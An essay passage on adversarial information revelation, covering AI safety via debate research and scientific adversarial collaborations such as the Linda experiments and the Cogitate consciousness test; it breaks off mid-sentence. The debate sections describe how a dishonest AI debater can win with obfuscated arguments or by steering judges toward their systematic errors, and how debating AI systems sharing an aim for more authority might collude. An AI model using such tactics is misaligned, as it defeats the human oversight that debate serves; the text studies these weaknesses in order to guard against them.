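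Suppose camp A knows which machine farmers used to harvest each field, and camp B knows how many animals died in each field. Neither list is useful to a student alone, but together they show which machines kill the fewest animals, which both camps would be glad for her to know. But neither camp gains anything by publishing its list if the other withholds its own, so both lists may go unpublished. A single organisation that held both would have published them, so in that case the student is worse off because the evidence was divided between rivals.

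Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the camps reveal at least as much as they would have revealed together. On the question of their own authority, they would have agreed to hide everything unfavourable, so they may still reveal very little.

Competition tends to be more informative when senders have more freedom to choose their signals. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), any sender can choose any kind of signal, including one that depends on what the others choose, and greater competition tends to increase information. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender also increased the receiver's information and earnings, but the senders still did not reveal everything.

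### How much a limited judge can decide

Computer scientists instead assume that the advisers are much more capable than the judge, and ask how difficult a problem she can settle by listening to them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise work too complicated for them to check.

An AI adviser might claim that White can force a win within ten moves in a board game where each player has ten possible moves at every turn. To prove this alone, the adviser would have to show an answer to each of the ten billion sequences of replies Black could make. If an opponent plays Black against the adviser, the judge needs to see only one game and check its final position. If both sides play as well as possible, White wins within ten moves exactly when the claim is true.

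Irving and colleagues generalised this using two standard classes of problem. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof of reasonable length that a judge can check quickly. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Here "reasonable" and "quickly" mean that the proof length, memory or time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge with limited time can decide any question in NP by listening to one adviser, and any question in PSPACE by listening to two who argue as well as possible. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

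This theorem assumes a judge who has little time but never misjudges the final position, and debaters who can find the best move however hard it is to find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side may need exponentially many steps, which no real system could manage. Irving and colleagues wrote that their theorem left out many important considerations.

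In an AI debate, the debaters are opposed because one's reward is the other's loss. Milgrom and Roberts had to assume that the parties disagreed about each question, but the designer of an AI debate can create this opposition on any question. In principle, two AI systems would then expose each other even when debating how much authority AI systems should have. But the reward guarantees this only if the systems actually aim to win the debate. If both picked up some other aim in training that more authority would serve, they are in the same position as the two camps and might collude.

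### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described a problem that arises when debaters have realistic limits. A dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to show how a dishonest debater can win with a false argument whose error the honest debater can't locate. A quick test shows that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that a widely used form of encryption depends on that difficulty. The dishonest debater claims that the product is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is false for at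 least one range, but has to choose which range to challenge. If it chooses wrongly, the dishonest debater's claim about that range is true, and the dishonest debater wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that similar arguments had already arisen unplanned in earlier experiments, so the problem is not confined to number theory.

For many centuries, people knew that Zeno was wrong to conclude that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise, but they could not agree on which step of his argument was wrong. Similarly, a student whose tutor leads her through thirty plausible steps to a monstrous moral conclusion may be right to reject it without knowing which step is wrong. But a sound argument for a surprising conclusion could look exactly the same to her.

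Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of work. But this gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that the judge and debaters could concentrate on a small part of a very long argument.

### Probabilities in place of a search

In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward that grows with the size of the error.

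Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice will most likely pick a true part, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his estimate there will be off by about one point. She earns almost nothing, because she cannot find the flaw either.

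Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this while working not too much harder than Alice, and that he will win on average against false arguments. But a dishonest Bob could also try to defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. An honest Alice is certain of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the parts cannot do much damage to the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most

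ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and this gives ρ = 4. A proof of 1,000 steps in which every step is essential has ρ = 1,000, since a 0.1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion false every time.

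Some correct arguments will therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because nobody in the debate can tell a fragile true argument from a fragile false one, and rejecting both is safer. The restriction may not matter much for a moral argument with four premises, where ρ is also 4. A long chain of thought experiments would fare much worse, perhaps rightly when every step is an uncertain intuition.

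The theorem also calls for a little caution because an earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error. The guarantee still applies only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has chosen.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. Bob chooses which subclaim to pursue, as in the original form of debate, but he can also object that Alice's argument is too fragile, and if he shows this, she loses. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, when no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers she relies on must then fail to support her. If Bob picks one at random, he has a 25% chance of catching her, and after ten tries he will have caught her about 94% of the time. If she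 claims that 50 out of 99 papers support her, he would have to check all 50, but he can instead object that a single mistake would overturn her majority. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every individual question, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do essentially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. They think further progress will require giving up that restriction.

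### Judges who make predictable mistakes

All these theorems treat the human judge's answers to the small final questions as the standard of truth. This is reasonable when the question is whether a line of code returns the right value. In a moral debate, the final question might be whether it is wrong to kill a painlessly stunned chicken. The theorems would then guarantee only that the debate reaches the conclusion that follows from the judge's own verdicts on such cases, not that those verdicts are correct.

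Even on factual questions, people make mistakes, and the debaters may learn which ones. Suppose a debate could end at any of 10,000 small questions, and the judge would answer 99% of them correctly and the other 100 incorrectly. A dishonest debater can build an argument whose one false step is among those 100. When the opponent points to the false step, the judge wrongly accepts it as true. Her high average accuracy does not prevent this, because the dishonest debater chose the question.

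Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examined this weakness, known as judge hacking, in a 2026 paper. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the paper as arguing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. They add that Voudouris and his co-authors want researchers to study the worst claims a debater could steer towards, since average performance may hide the danger.

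The case for a jury comes from probability. If each juror is right 70% of the time and the jurors err independently, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. But on a question that misleads people, each juror might be right only 30% of the time. A majority of seven would then be right 13% of the time, and adding more jurors would make things worse. If all the jurors make exactly the same mistakes, a majority of seven is no more accurate than a single juror.

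Measurements on AI judges suggest that shared mistakes are a real concern. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues filled panels with copies of one model and gave most of the copies the same false belief. Majority voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion among the judges improved accuracy only in panels of seven that combined different models. Those judges also had different assigned personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which difference helped.

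A jury for the student's question about meat would need people who make different mistakes. Seven people who grew up eating meat might all dismiss the same objection before either debater finished explaining it. A juror from a family that has been vegetarian for generations would probably take that objection seriously, but she could share other assumptions with the rest, such as that insects do not matter. The two debaters could leave those assumptions unchallenged as long as neither would gain by raising them.

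## Adversarial collaborations in science and their results

The theorems describe what opponents will reveal if certain assumptions hold. There is also a short record of what happens when real opponents test each other. Scientists have run adversarial collaborations since at least the 1980s, but when Isch and colleagues looked for them in 2022, they found only 18.

### A difference in the instructions

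Psychologists once disagreed about whether people work harder towards a goal they helped to choose. Miriam Erez had found that they do, while Gary Latham had found that people committed themselves just as strongly to a goal somebody else had set, as long as it was equally difficult. Latham and Erez designed four experiments together to find out why their results differed, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and the three described the work in 1988.

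The main cause was how the experimenters presented an assigned goal. Erez's experimenters only told people what the goal was, while Latham's also gave them a reason for it. People who heard a reason were about as committed as people who had helped choose the goal, and people who got only an order were less committed.

Both earlier findings were therefore correct for the instructions that produced them. Each laboratory had probably considered its wording routine. Someone who read only one laboratory's papers would have learned a general rule about participation, without learning that it depended on a few sentences in a script. The collaboration's result is close to the best a learner can hope for, because it revealed a condition that neither camp had mentioned. It was also a fairly easy case, because neither scientist had to admit that the original experiments were wrong.

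### Three experiments on one phrase

The dispute about Linda ended less neatly. Hertwig, who thought people were reading "and" as "or", expected his phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" to remove the error, and Kahneman did not. Mellers and colleagues gave separate groups of students different descriptions and asked each group how many of 100 women like Linda fit theirs. The students have made the error if the average estimate for feminist bank tellers is higher than the average for bank tellers.

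| Average estimate, out of 100 women | Experiment 1: one other job to estimate | Experiment 2: nothing else to estimate | Experiment 3: five other categories to rank and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Feminist bank tellers, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, students also estimated how many of the women were high school teachers. They made the error with both phrases, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then used his turn to propose removing the extra question. The error disappeared with his phrase but not with plain "and". Kahneman used his turn to propose adding five extra categories, and the error came back with both phrases.

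Each man's proposed experiment supported his own view. Kahneman had warned that theorists intuitively choose experiments likely to suit them, and this seems to have happened here even with an opponent watching. But because the two collaborated, readers got the results together in one article. If Hertwig had worked alone, he might have published the second experiment as proof that the error came from the wording, and Kahneman could have published the other two as proof that it did not.

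They still disagreed about what the results meant. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but left the estimate for his phrase almost unchanged. He concluded that an experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask about. Kahneman thought the extra questions led people to compare Linda with a mental picture of a typical feminist bank teller, while a single question made them read the words more carefully. He admitted he had come up with this explanation after seeing the data. The comparison between experiments is also slightly unreliable, because the third used students in California and the first two used students in Ohio.

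Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that the experiments had identified conditions in which people avoid the error. But Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by the first and third experiments, while Hertwig thought it too early to say that ambiguity played no part in them. Kahneman suggested having people mark a diagram of overlapping circles to show which meaning they had in mind.

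Hertwig and Kahneman had also both predicted that people would avoid the error if the description read "bank tellers who are feminists", which hardly anyone could take to mean "or". Both were wrong. In the first experiment the average for this phrase was 34.6, ten points above the average for bank tellers. A debate between them would probably never have exposed the mistake, since neither had any reason to raise it. Opponents who run an experiment can discover an error they share if they happen to test the assumption behind it.

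Two decades later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 participants. They found the error again for Linda, with no support for the ambiguity explanation, but found no error for James, a second fictional person in the original study. The outside team did more to settle the argument about "and" than the original collaboration had, though it could do so partly because the two camps had left an agreed test that anyone could repeat.

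### A believer and a sceptic

Marilyn Schlitz believes that some people have psychic abilities, and Richard Wiseman does not. Each had tested whether people can sense an unseen person staring at them, and only Schlitz's study gave positive results. *Experimenter effects and the remote detection of staring* describes their first joint attempt to find out why. The two ran separate experiments in the same place, with the same equipment, procedures and participant pool. The experimenter sat in one room and watched the participant in another over a one-way video link.

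*Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006) summarised this work and reported a further study. In each joint project, Schlitz and Wiseman both tried to use thought alone to influence the electrical activity of a distant person's skin, which changes with arousal. In the first two projects, as before, Schlitz obtained significant results and Wiseman did not, but in the new study neither did.

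After the first two results, believers could say that Schlitz had an ability Wiseman lacked, or that she put people in a more receptive mood, while sceptics could suspect chance or a small flaw in how she ran her sessions. The shared protocol had ruled out differences in equipment and in the pool of participants, but it did not cover everything the experimenters did. Watt, a parapsychologist who also worked on the 2006 study, later interviewed both Schlitz and Wiseman (Watt, 2005) because there was so little evidence of how such experimenters behave before a session or treat the people they test.

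The third study somewhat favours the sceptic, because a real difference between the experimenters should have shown up again, but it does not prove that the earlier results were flukes. A learner can still get more from the three studies than from either person's separate work, because Schlitz agreed to conditions under which her effect might fail and co-authored the article reporting the failure.

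### What participants reported

Isch and colleagues wrote to all 87 people involved in the 18 projects they had found. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects replied. Twenty-four filled in a survey and the others gave interviews. Three had served as arbiters, and most of the rest had been adversaries.

Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, because they had to justify choices that colleagues on their own side would have let pass. Most also thought the finished study was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. When asked about conflict, participants most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven would do it again, although nine of those would want the right circumstances, such as a carefully chosen opponent.

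The researchers also asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% of respondents said someone had, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Several in this last group said the project had shown when each side's idea holds. One objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

Participants often said that the results had supported their own view more than their opponent's, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough, given the evidence. No one said that the results had favoured the other side. A result that favours one camp goes against the other, so in a fair sample, accurate reports of the two kinds should roughly balance. Either the people who did badly were less likely to reply, or some of them replied without realising they had done badly. Isch and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and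 say they know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side has openly admitted thorough defeat.

The arbiters, who had less reason to flatter either camp, mostly described mixed results. One who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the evidence had not called for it because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. This suggests that motivated reasoning only partly explains why participants held on to their views.

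Selection bias is a more serious problem for the rest of the survey. All 29 respondents came from projects that had reached publication or were close to it. Isch and colleagues had found one collaboration that broke down, after which the two sides published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a project answered. The finding that conflict is rare is the least reliable, because a quarrel bad enough to end a project would also have removed everyone involved from the sample.

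Selection may also happen earlier, when researchers are invited to collaborate. Those who suspect that their theory is weak have good reason to decline, and if they do, the theories that most need a hostile test will rarely get one. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who work with a theory's main proponents but are less invested in it. They also recommend surveying participants before and after a project, because their own figures rely on people's memories of their earlier views.

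A longer project on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, gives a more encouraging picture of how views change. Three laboratories with different theories worked together for several years, and two of them ran each study at the same time. Cowan and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Scientific Views Change?*, argue that senior researchers will not usually give up a favoured theory, but they have to adjust it to fit a growing set of findings that they have all accepted, so the theories come to resemble each other. Researchers can avoid such adjustments much more easily after a single study.

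### Whether scientists should have to do it

Cory Clark wants publishers, employers and funders to reward adversarial collaboration, and she and her co-authors have listed 60 debates that could use it. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025), which she wrote with Stephen Ceci, Lee Jussim and Wendy Williams, argues for it using an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In a passage Mayo quotes in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, the four write that scientists should accept a claim only after it has passed tests designed to find its flaws. Each camp is strongly motivated to test the other's predictions this way, so readers can have more confidence in what both conclude.

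Jussim supports adversarial collaboration but disagrees with Kahneman's reason for it. In the online discussion with Clark and Ferguson, he rejected Kahneman's statement that "controversy is a waste of effort", pointing out that some mistakes can be corrected without an experiment. His example was an influential review that classed Stalin and Castro as conservatives because they had tried to preserve the status quo once in power. The mistake is in the review's definition of a conservative, and the obvious way to correct it is to publish a criticism.

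This objection seems right and also counts against one of Kahneman's proposals. Mellers and colleagues wanted editors to make adversaries collaborate before, or instead of, publishing separate replies. If a critic could publish only with the target's cooperation, the target could delay the criticism by being slow or difficult. The arbiter's right to publish with one side alone would not help, because it applies only after a project has begun. Learners are better off if critics can still publish ordinary criticism when their opponents will not work with them.

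Christopher Ferguson has taken part in a couple of adversarial collaborations and found that they work best when the participants like each other and are curious about whether they are wrong. He doubts that many scientists are in that position. He also said that journals benefit from hostile exchanges because readers enjoy them. Many researchers see their subject in moral terms, he said, and he asked why they would help someone they consider immoral to produce a finding that could lead to bad policy. Jussim replied that he and Clark were arguing for what scientists should do, whereas Ferguson was predicting what they would do.

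Both can be right, but Ferguson's prediction matters a good deal to the learner. She most needs a joint test when the camps despise each other, as vegetarian campaigners and livestock farmers sometimes do. Such camps are also the least likely to volunteer, though an outside funder can sometimes persuade them. The largest adversarial collaboration so far began this way, in a field where the camps had been arguing for years.

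### Two theories of consciousness

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a series of collaborations between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. The first compared global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known defender is Stanislas Dehaene, with integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed. According to workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely to other areas. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with Φ, a mathematical measure of how far a system's parts affect one another as a unified whole. Its supporters expect the physical basis of consciousness to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

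Proponents of both theories endorsed a set of predictions before a group of researchers called the Cogitate Consortium ran the test. The researchers showed 256 people images such as faces and objects, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They measured blood flow in the brain with functional MRI, magnetic fields outside the head with magnetoencephalography (MEG), and electrical activity with electrodes that surgeons had already placed inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

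The consortium used the first third of the MRI and MEG data to develop its analyses, then committed to them in a preregistration dated December 2022 and kept the other two-thirds for the test. It sorted the possible results into passes, failures and "challenges", which would count against a theory without being conclusive. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

| Prediction | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
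|---|---|---|
| 1. Where the brain holds information about what a person sees | Mixed: prefrontal areas held an image's category but little about other features, such as which way a face was turned | Consistent with the prediction that areas at the back hold this information |
| 2. How long the activity lasts | Mostly failed: a second burst should have followed when the image vanished, and generally did not | Consistent: activity in some areas at the back lasted as long as the image |
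| 3. Which areas synchronise their activity | Failed under the agreed analysis | Failed: synchrony was brief and at low frequencies |

The results challenged both theories, as one would hope from a test that neither camp controlled. The consortium called the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, but acknowledged that the result might be due to too few electrodes in the early visual areas, where the brain first processes what the eyes see.

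Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi, writing for integrated information theory, accepted that the third prediction had no support but argued that the data were not good enough to test it. They counted twelve electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with several hundred in the prefrontal cortex. They objected that the consortium had loosened its rule about which electrodes to include, which the consortium had itself listed as a departure from the plan. They also suggested that the synchrony might exist at lower frequencies than those the analysis emphasised.

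Dehaene attributed the results that went against workspace theory to poor electrode coverage and coarse signals. He also questioned whether people had been conscious of each image for as long as it was on the screen, although all parties had agreed beforehand to assume this.

Some of these objections may well be correct, and twelve electrodes is not many. But Koch had described this kind of response a year earlier in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's podcast *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science & Better Scientists* (2024), where he said that scientists "invent all sorts of reasons" why conflicting data cannot be right. Lucia Melloni, one of the consortium's leaders, says in the same podcast that adversaries should agree in advance to change their minds if the results go against them. She adds that the project taught her that proponents don't need to change their minds,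 because science is a long process and other people can read the results.

In September 2023, after the consortium had presented its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory that had now been seriously tested, because they thought the predictions had little to do with its central claims. They did not criticize how skilfully the teams had run the experiments. In a later *Nature Neuroscience* commentary, critics argued that researchers' usual stand-ins for Φ measure something else, and that the theory's central claims therefore remain unestablished.

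"Pseudoscience" is a strong word for a theory whose supporters had just risked some of its predictions in a test. But the complaint about the predictions had merit, because the two camps had negotiated for years over what to measure without agreeing which part of each theory the measurements would test.

### Crediting the theory and blaming the measurement

In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) tries to close that gap. He begins with what he calls the one-way evidential ratchet. Proponents can count a successful prediction as evidence for their whole theory, but blame a failed one on an assumption that made the test possible, such as where the electrodes were or which frequencies the researchers analysed. If they decide which to do after seeing the result, a theory can gain support from successful predictions without losing any when predictions fail.

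He finds an example in Dehaene's commentary. Dehaene said the experiment could not test the mathematical core of integrated information theory. He expressed no similar reservation about the core of his own theory, and treated a brief burst of prefrontal activity as confirming it.

To see why this is a mistake, one can start from a simple fact about probability. Call the part of the theory under test K, its rival H, and the predicted result E. If E is more likely under K than under H, any other result must be less likely under K than under H, because the probabilities for each side add up to one:

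if P(E | K) > P(E | H), then 1 − P(E | K) < 1 − P(E | H)

Chis-Ciure calls this the No-Free-Confirmation Lemma. Suppose the predicted result has an 80% chance of occurring if K is true and a 40% chance if H is true. Someone who starts undecided between them should be 67% confident in K if the result occurs and 25% confident if it doesn't.

Now suppose a proponent maintains that a failure would show only that the measurement was faulty, and would be no evidence about the core of the theory. The chance of failure must then be the same whether the core is true or false, say 30%. The chance of success is therefore 70% either way, so a success leaves an undecided person still 50% confident in the core, like the student whose tutor raised only objections she could answer.

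The lemma shows only that some possible result would count against K, not which one. It applies only when researchers have stated how likely each result is under each theory, which the parties to the Cogitate project had not done for the cores of their theories. So Chis-Ciure adds the Reach Principle, a rule about what scientists may claim in public, under which a success "reaches only as deep as its matching failure would have cut".

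"Deep" here means how much of a theory's identity a failure would threaten. A fault in a measuring technique is shallow. The claim that consciousness depends on synchrony between particular areas is deeper, and the claim that consciousness is identical to a certain mathematical structure is deeper still. Proponents can count a test as a success for that last claim only if they named beforehand a result of that test that would have counted against it, or against something at least as deep.

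He illustrates the rule with two camps that hold the same theory and run the same experiment. One says in advance that success will support its account of how the brain produces consciousness and that failure will count against it. The other says that success will support the theory's mathematical core but that failure will count only against the measuring technique. If both succeed, the first camp may claim support for its account, while the second may claim only that its technique performed as expected.

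Chis-Ciure would have the parties write all this into the preregistration. For every possible result, they would state how good the data must be, which part of each theory the result would count for or against, and what, if anything, the proponents have agreed to change. Proponents could still revise a theory afterwards, but the revised version would count as a new theory, with support only for the parts that had not changed, and the old version's failure would stay on the record.

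### Whether the rule is too strict

A statistician might object that it is often reasonable to blame the measurement. Suppose researchers are 80% sure of a theory's core and 60% sure of an assumption about how to measure it. The experiment has a 90% chance of succeeding if both are right and a 20% chance otherwise. Bayes's rule gives the following:

| Confidence in | Before the experiment | After a failure | After a success |
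|---|---|---|---|
| The core of the theory | 80% | 66% | 93% |
| The measurement assumption | 60% | 31% | 85% |

After a failure, the assumption loses about half its credibility and the core loses much less, so proponents who mostly blame the measurement are reasoning well. The Reach Principle permits this because it requires only that the core could lose credibility, not that it share the blame equally with the assumption. Here a failure lowers the core's credibility by 14 percentage points. Proponents may not, however, claim the rise from 80% to 93% after a success while denying that a failure would have lowered the core's credibility at all.

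Chis-Ciure also considers the opposite worry, that proponents might satisfy the rule on paper by naming a result that would barely affect the core. He replies that the principle only limits which part of a theory can be counted as supported, and leaves other methods to determine how strong the support is. This is a weakness for non-specialist readers, who might see that a theory's core was officially "at risk" without noticing that the risk was tiny.

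Rivals may also find it hard to agree about depth. Chis-Ciure cites two analyses of the prediction about synchrony. In one, all three of Cogitate's predictions were quite peripheral to the theories because they depended on many assumptions about the brain. In the other, which mapped the claims of integrated information theory as a network, the synchrony prediction was the most important of all those about the brain. He thinks both may be correct, because a prediction's place in a theory does not determine what its failure should count against. The parties have to decide that, and he has not yet shown that opposed camps can do so.

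### The third prediction

The third prediction from integrated information theory was that early visual areas would synchronize with areas that respond to faces or objects, starting about a third of a second after an image appeared and continuing until it vanished. The test was whether signals from the two areas kept a consistent rhythm relative to each other, and they did so only briefly.

According to Chis-Ciure, this result can count against the theory's account of how the brain produces consciousness, but not against its more fundamental claims, because everyone had placed the mathematics of Φ outside the test. If Boly, Koch and Tononi are right that the data were too poor, the result doesn't count against that account either. Chis-Ciure takes no position on the quality of the data. He wants to keep the parties' dispute over whether the test was adequate separate from the question of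 what an adequate test would have shown.

He then asks what would have happened if the prediction had succeeded. The preregistration defined a pass and a failure but did not specify which part of the theory a pass would support. Proponents could have presented a pass as evidence for the mathematical core, even though a failure could not have counted against it. Because this case is hypothetical, it shows only that the rules would have allowed the exaggeration.

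The preregistration also left open which image durations and frequencies counted. Its summary required synchrony for images of every duration, but the detailed plans left out the half-second images. The preregistration did not restrict the frequencies, yet the published article and the theory's proponents later described the prediction as one about gamma waves, which are fast rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. If the researchers had found synchrony at a lower frequency, the two camps might have disagreed about whether the prediction had succeeded, and both could have cited the documents in support.

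The agreed method found no support for the third prediction of either integrated information theory or workspace theory. The consortium then tried another way of measuring connections between brain areas, and some of those results fitted workspace theory. The consortium labelled this analysis exploratory, and Chis-Ciure insists that it remain so until someone tests it afresh. He applies the same standard to integrated information theorists' suggestion about lower frequencies.

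Chis-Ciure, who has written on consciousness from the standpoint of integrated information theory, concludes that a failed prediction did not damage the theory's core. His principle is less convenient for the theory than a critic might think, because it also denies the core any credit. He says that proponents who keep the core out of reach of experiments cannot claim experimental support for it, which is close to what the signatories of the open letter were complaining about.

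### Who interprets an agreed test

After both camps agree on a test, someone still has to interpret the result. A learner who cannot follow the technical details will usually hear that interpretation from the camps.

In the dispute over meat, vegetarian campaigners and livestock farmers could agree to count how many mice die during a wheat harvest. If few died, the campaigners might announce that science had supported their diet, and if many died, they might say the researchers had trapped the mice in the wrong places. The farmers could do the same in reverse. Even though both camps had accepted the test in good faith, their followers would draw opposite conclusions from the same count. They would also be harder to persuade afterwards, because they would think their side had passed a test designed by its enemies.

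Opposition between the camps only partly helps with this. Once the results are in, each camp has good reason to point out that the other is claiming too much. Before then, both may prefer vague rules, which leave them free to claim a success and explain away a failure. Like the two campaign groups that both wanted authority over school lessons, neither camp gains by raising the objection. An arbiter or funder from neither camp is better placed to insist on exact rules, and can refuse to start collecting data until both camps have signed them.

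The learner can also check a camp's claims without knowing much about mice or brain waves. When a camp says that a result supports a belief, she can look in the preregistration for a result that would have counted against that belief. Suppose the campaigners had written that more than a certain number of dead mice per hectare would count against their claim that a vegetarian diet kills fewer animals. A lower number would then support that claim. It would not support their claim that killing animals for food is wrong, because they would have held that belief however many mice died.

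## Collaborations on disputes that no experiment can settle

Even if the campaigners and the farmers agreed on every fact about mice, cows and human diets, they could still disagree about whether a painless death harms a cow in a way that matters. In the Linda and consciousness projects, each side could name a result that would count against its view, but in a purely moral dispute neither side has such a result to write into the protocol.

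Other disputes are factual, but events will settle them too late to help anyone who has to decide what to do now. One example is whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Opposing camps have tried to work together on both kinds of dispute.

### A procedure for arguments

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller looked for an article in a philosophy journal that applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical philosophical dispute, and found none. Philosophers publish debate books, but the opponents mostly write separate essays and replies. In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026) propose their own procedure. The closest thing to a moral case that they cite is an article by Richter and Steinert on whether coercion in psychiatry can be justified.

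The procedure needs an advocate, who defends a theory, and a critic. Suppose the advocate is a vegetarian campaigner who defends the theory that it is wrong to kill any animal for food when plants would do, and the critic is a livestock farmer.

1. They identify the weak points of the theory, and try to agree on what sort of argument would answer the farmer's doubts or show that the theory has to change.
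2. The farmer puts the strongest version of the theory in his own words and practises defending it, while the campaigner corrects him.
3. The farmer develops objections, and the campaigner checks that none of them rests on a misunderstanding.
4. The campaigner answers using only ideas that the theory's defenders have already published. The two repeat the third and fourth steps, refining the objections as they go.
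5. They finish when one of them concedes something. Either the farmer accepts that the theory can meet an objection unchanged, though only with a new argument that was not obvious, or the campaigner accepts that the theory needs revising or adding to.

The restriction in the fourth step partly serves the same purpose as a written prediction in an experiment. An advocate who can add ideas whenever she likes will always have an answer, but under this rule she has to admit when she has added an idea.

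Suppose the farmer points out that a mussel is an animal and has no brain. The campaigner cannot find anything in her published theory that explains why killing it would be wrong, so she restricts the theory to animals that can feel. This is a real concession and would count as a success, but she gives up very little, and the two have not addressed the farmer's main belief, that there is nothing wrong with killing a cow that has lived well. McQueen and Müller deliberately don't require an advocate to abandon the theory or a critic to stop doubting it, because they think this is often unrealistic. The first step should direct both people towards the central disagreement, but they can meet the condition for success without reaching it.

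The advocate's checks prevent the caricatures that Kahneman complained about, but they also let her choose which objections to her own theory get through. She might dismiss an objection as a misunderstanding when the critic has understood her and rejects her starting point. A neutral mediator could stop this, but McQueen and Müller make the mediator optional.

They also think that if the advocate can answer every objection easily, the pair do not yet have a result worth publishing. Readers will therefore rarely hear about theories that passed without difficulty. Someone who read only the successful theoretical collaborations would probably think theories are harder to defend than they are. Mellers and her colleagues avoided this problem by having adversaries publish whatever they found.

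### Whether there is an external world

McQueen and Müller developed the procedure through two projects in which they exchanged roles. In one, McQueen defended a proposal he had devised with David Chalmers that consciousness causes quantum states to collapse, and Müller questioned whether anyone could still test it in practice. The dispute was theoretical, but a calculation could serve much of the purpose of an experiment. With Ian Durham as mediator, they worked through a minimal case and found that the equations needed a surprisingly large number of extra terms to make the rate of collapse reflect differences in quality between conscious states.

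In *Realism about the external world* (2026), McQueen and Müller disagree about what reality fundamentally consists of. McQueen is a realist, who believes in a physical world governed by laws. Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism, which holds that first-person states are fundamental and that the shared physical world emerges from them.

In Müller's theory, a pattern describes everything about you at a given moment, including memories you are not thinking about. He models it as a long string of 0s and 1s. The pattern is not located in any brain or place. You pass from one pattern to the next at random, and a continuation is more likely if a short computer program could produce it. After a long run of 1s, for instance, the next digit is very probably another 1. Müller can prove that your experience may come to unfold as if you lived in a world with stable laws. The chance of this happening for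 a particular world is at least

2^(−K)

where K is the length, in digits, of the shortest program that simulates what would happen to you in that world. Simpler worlds are therefore favoured.

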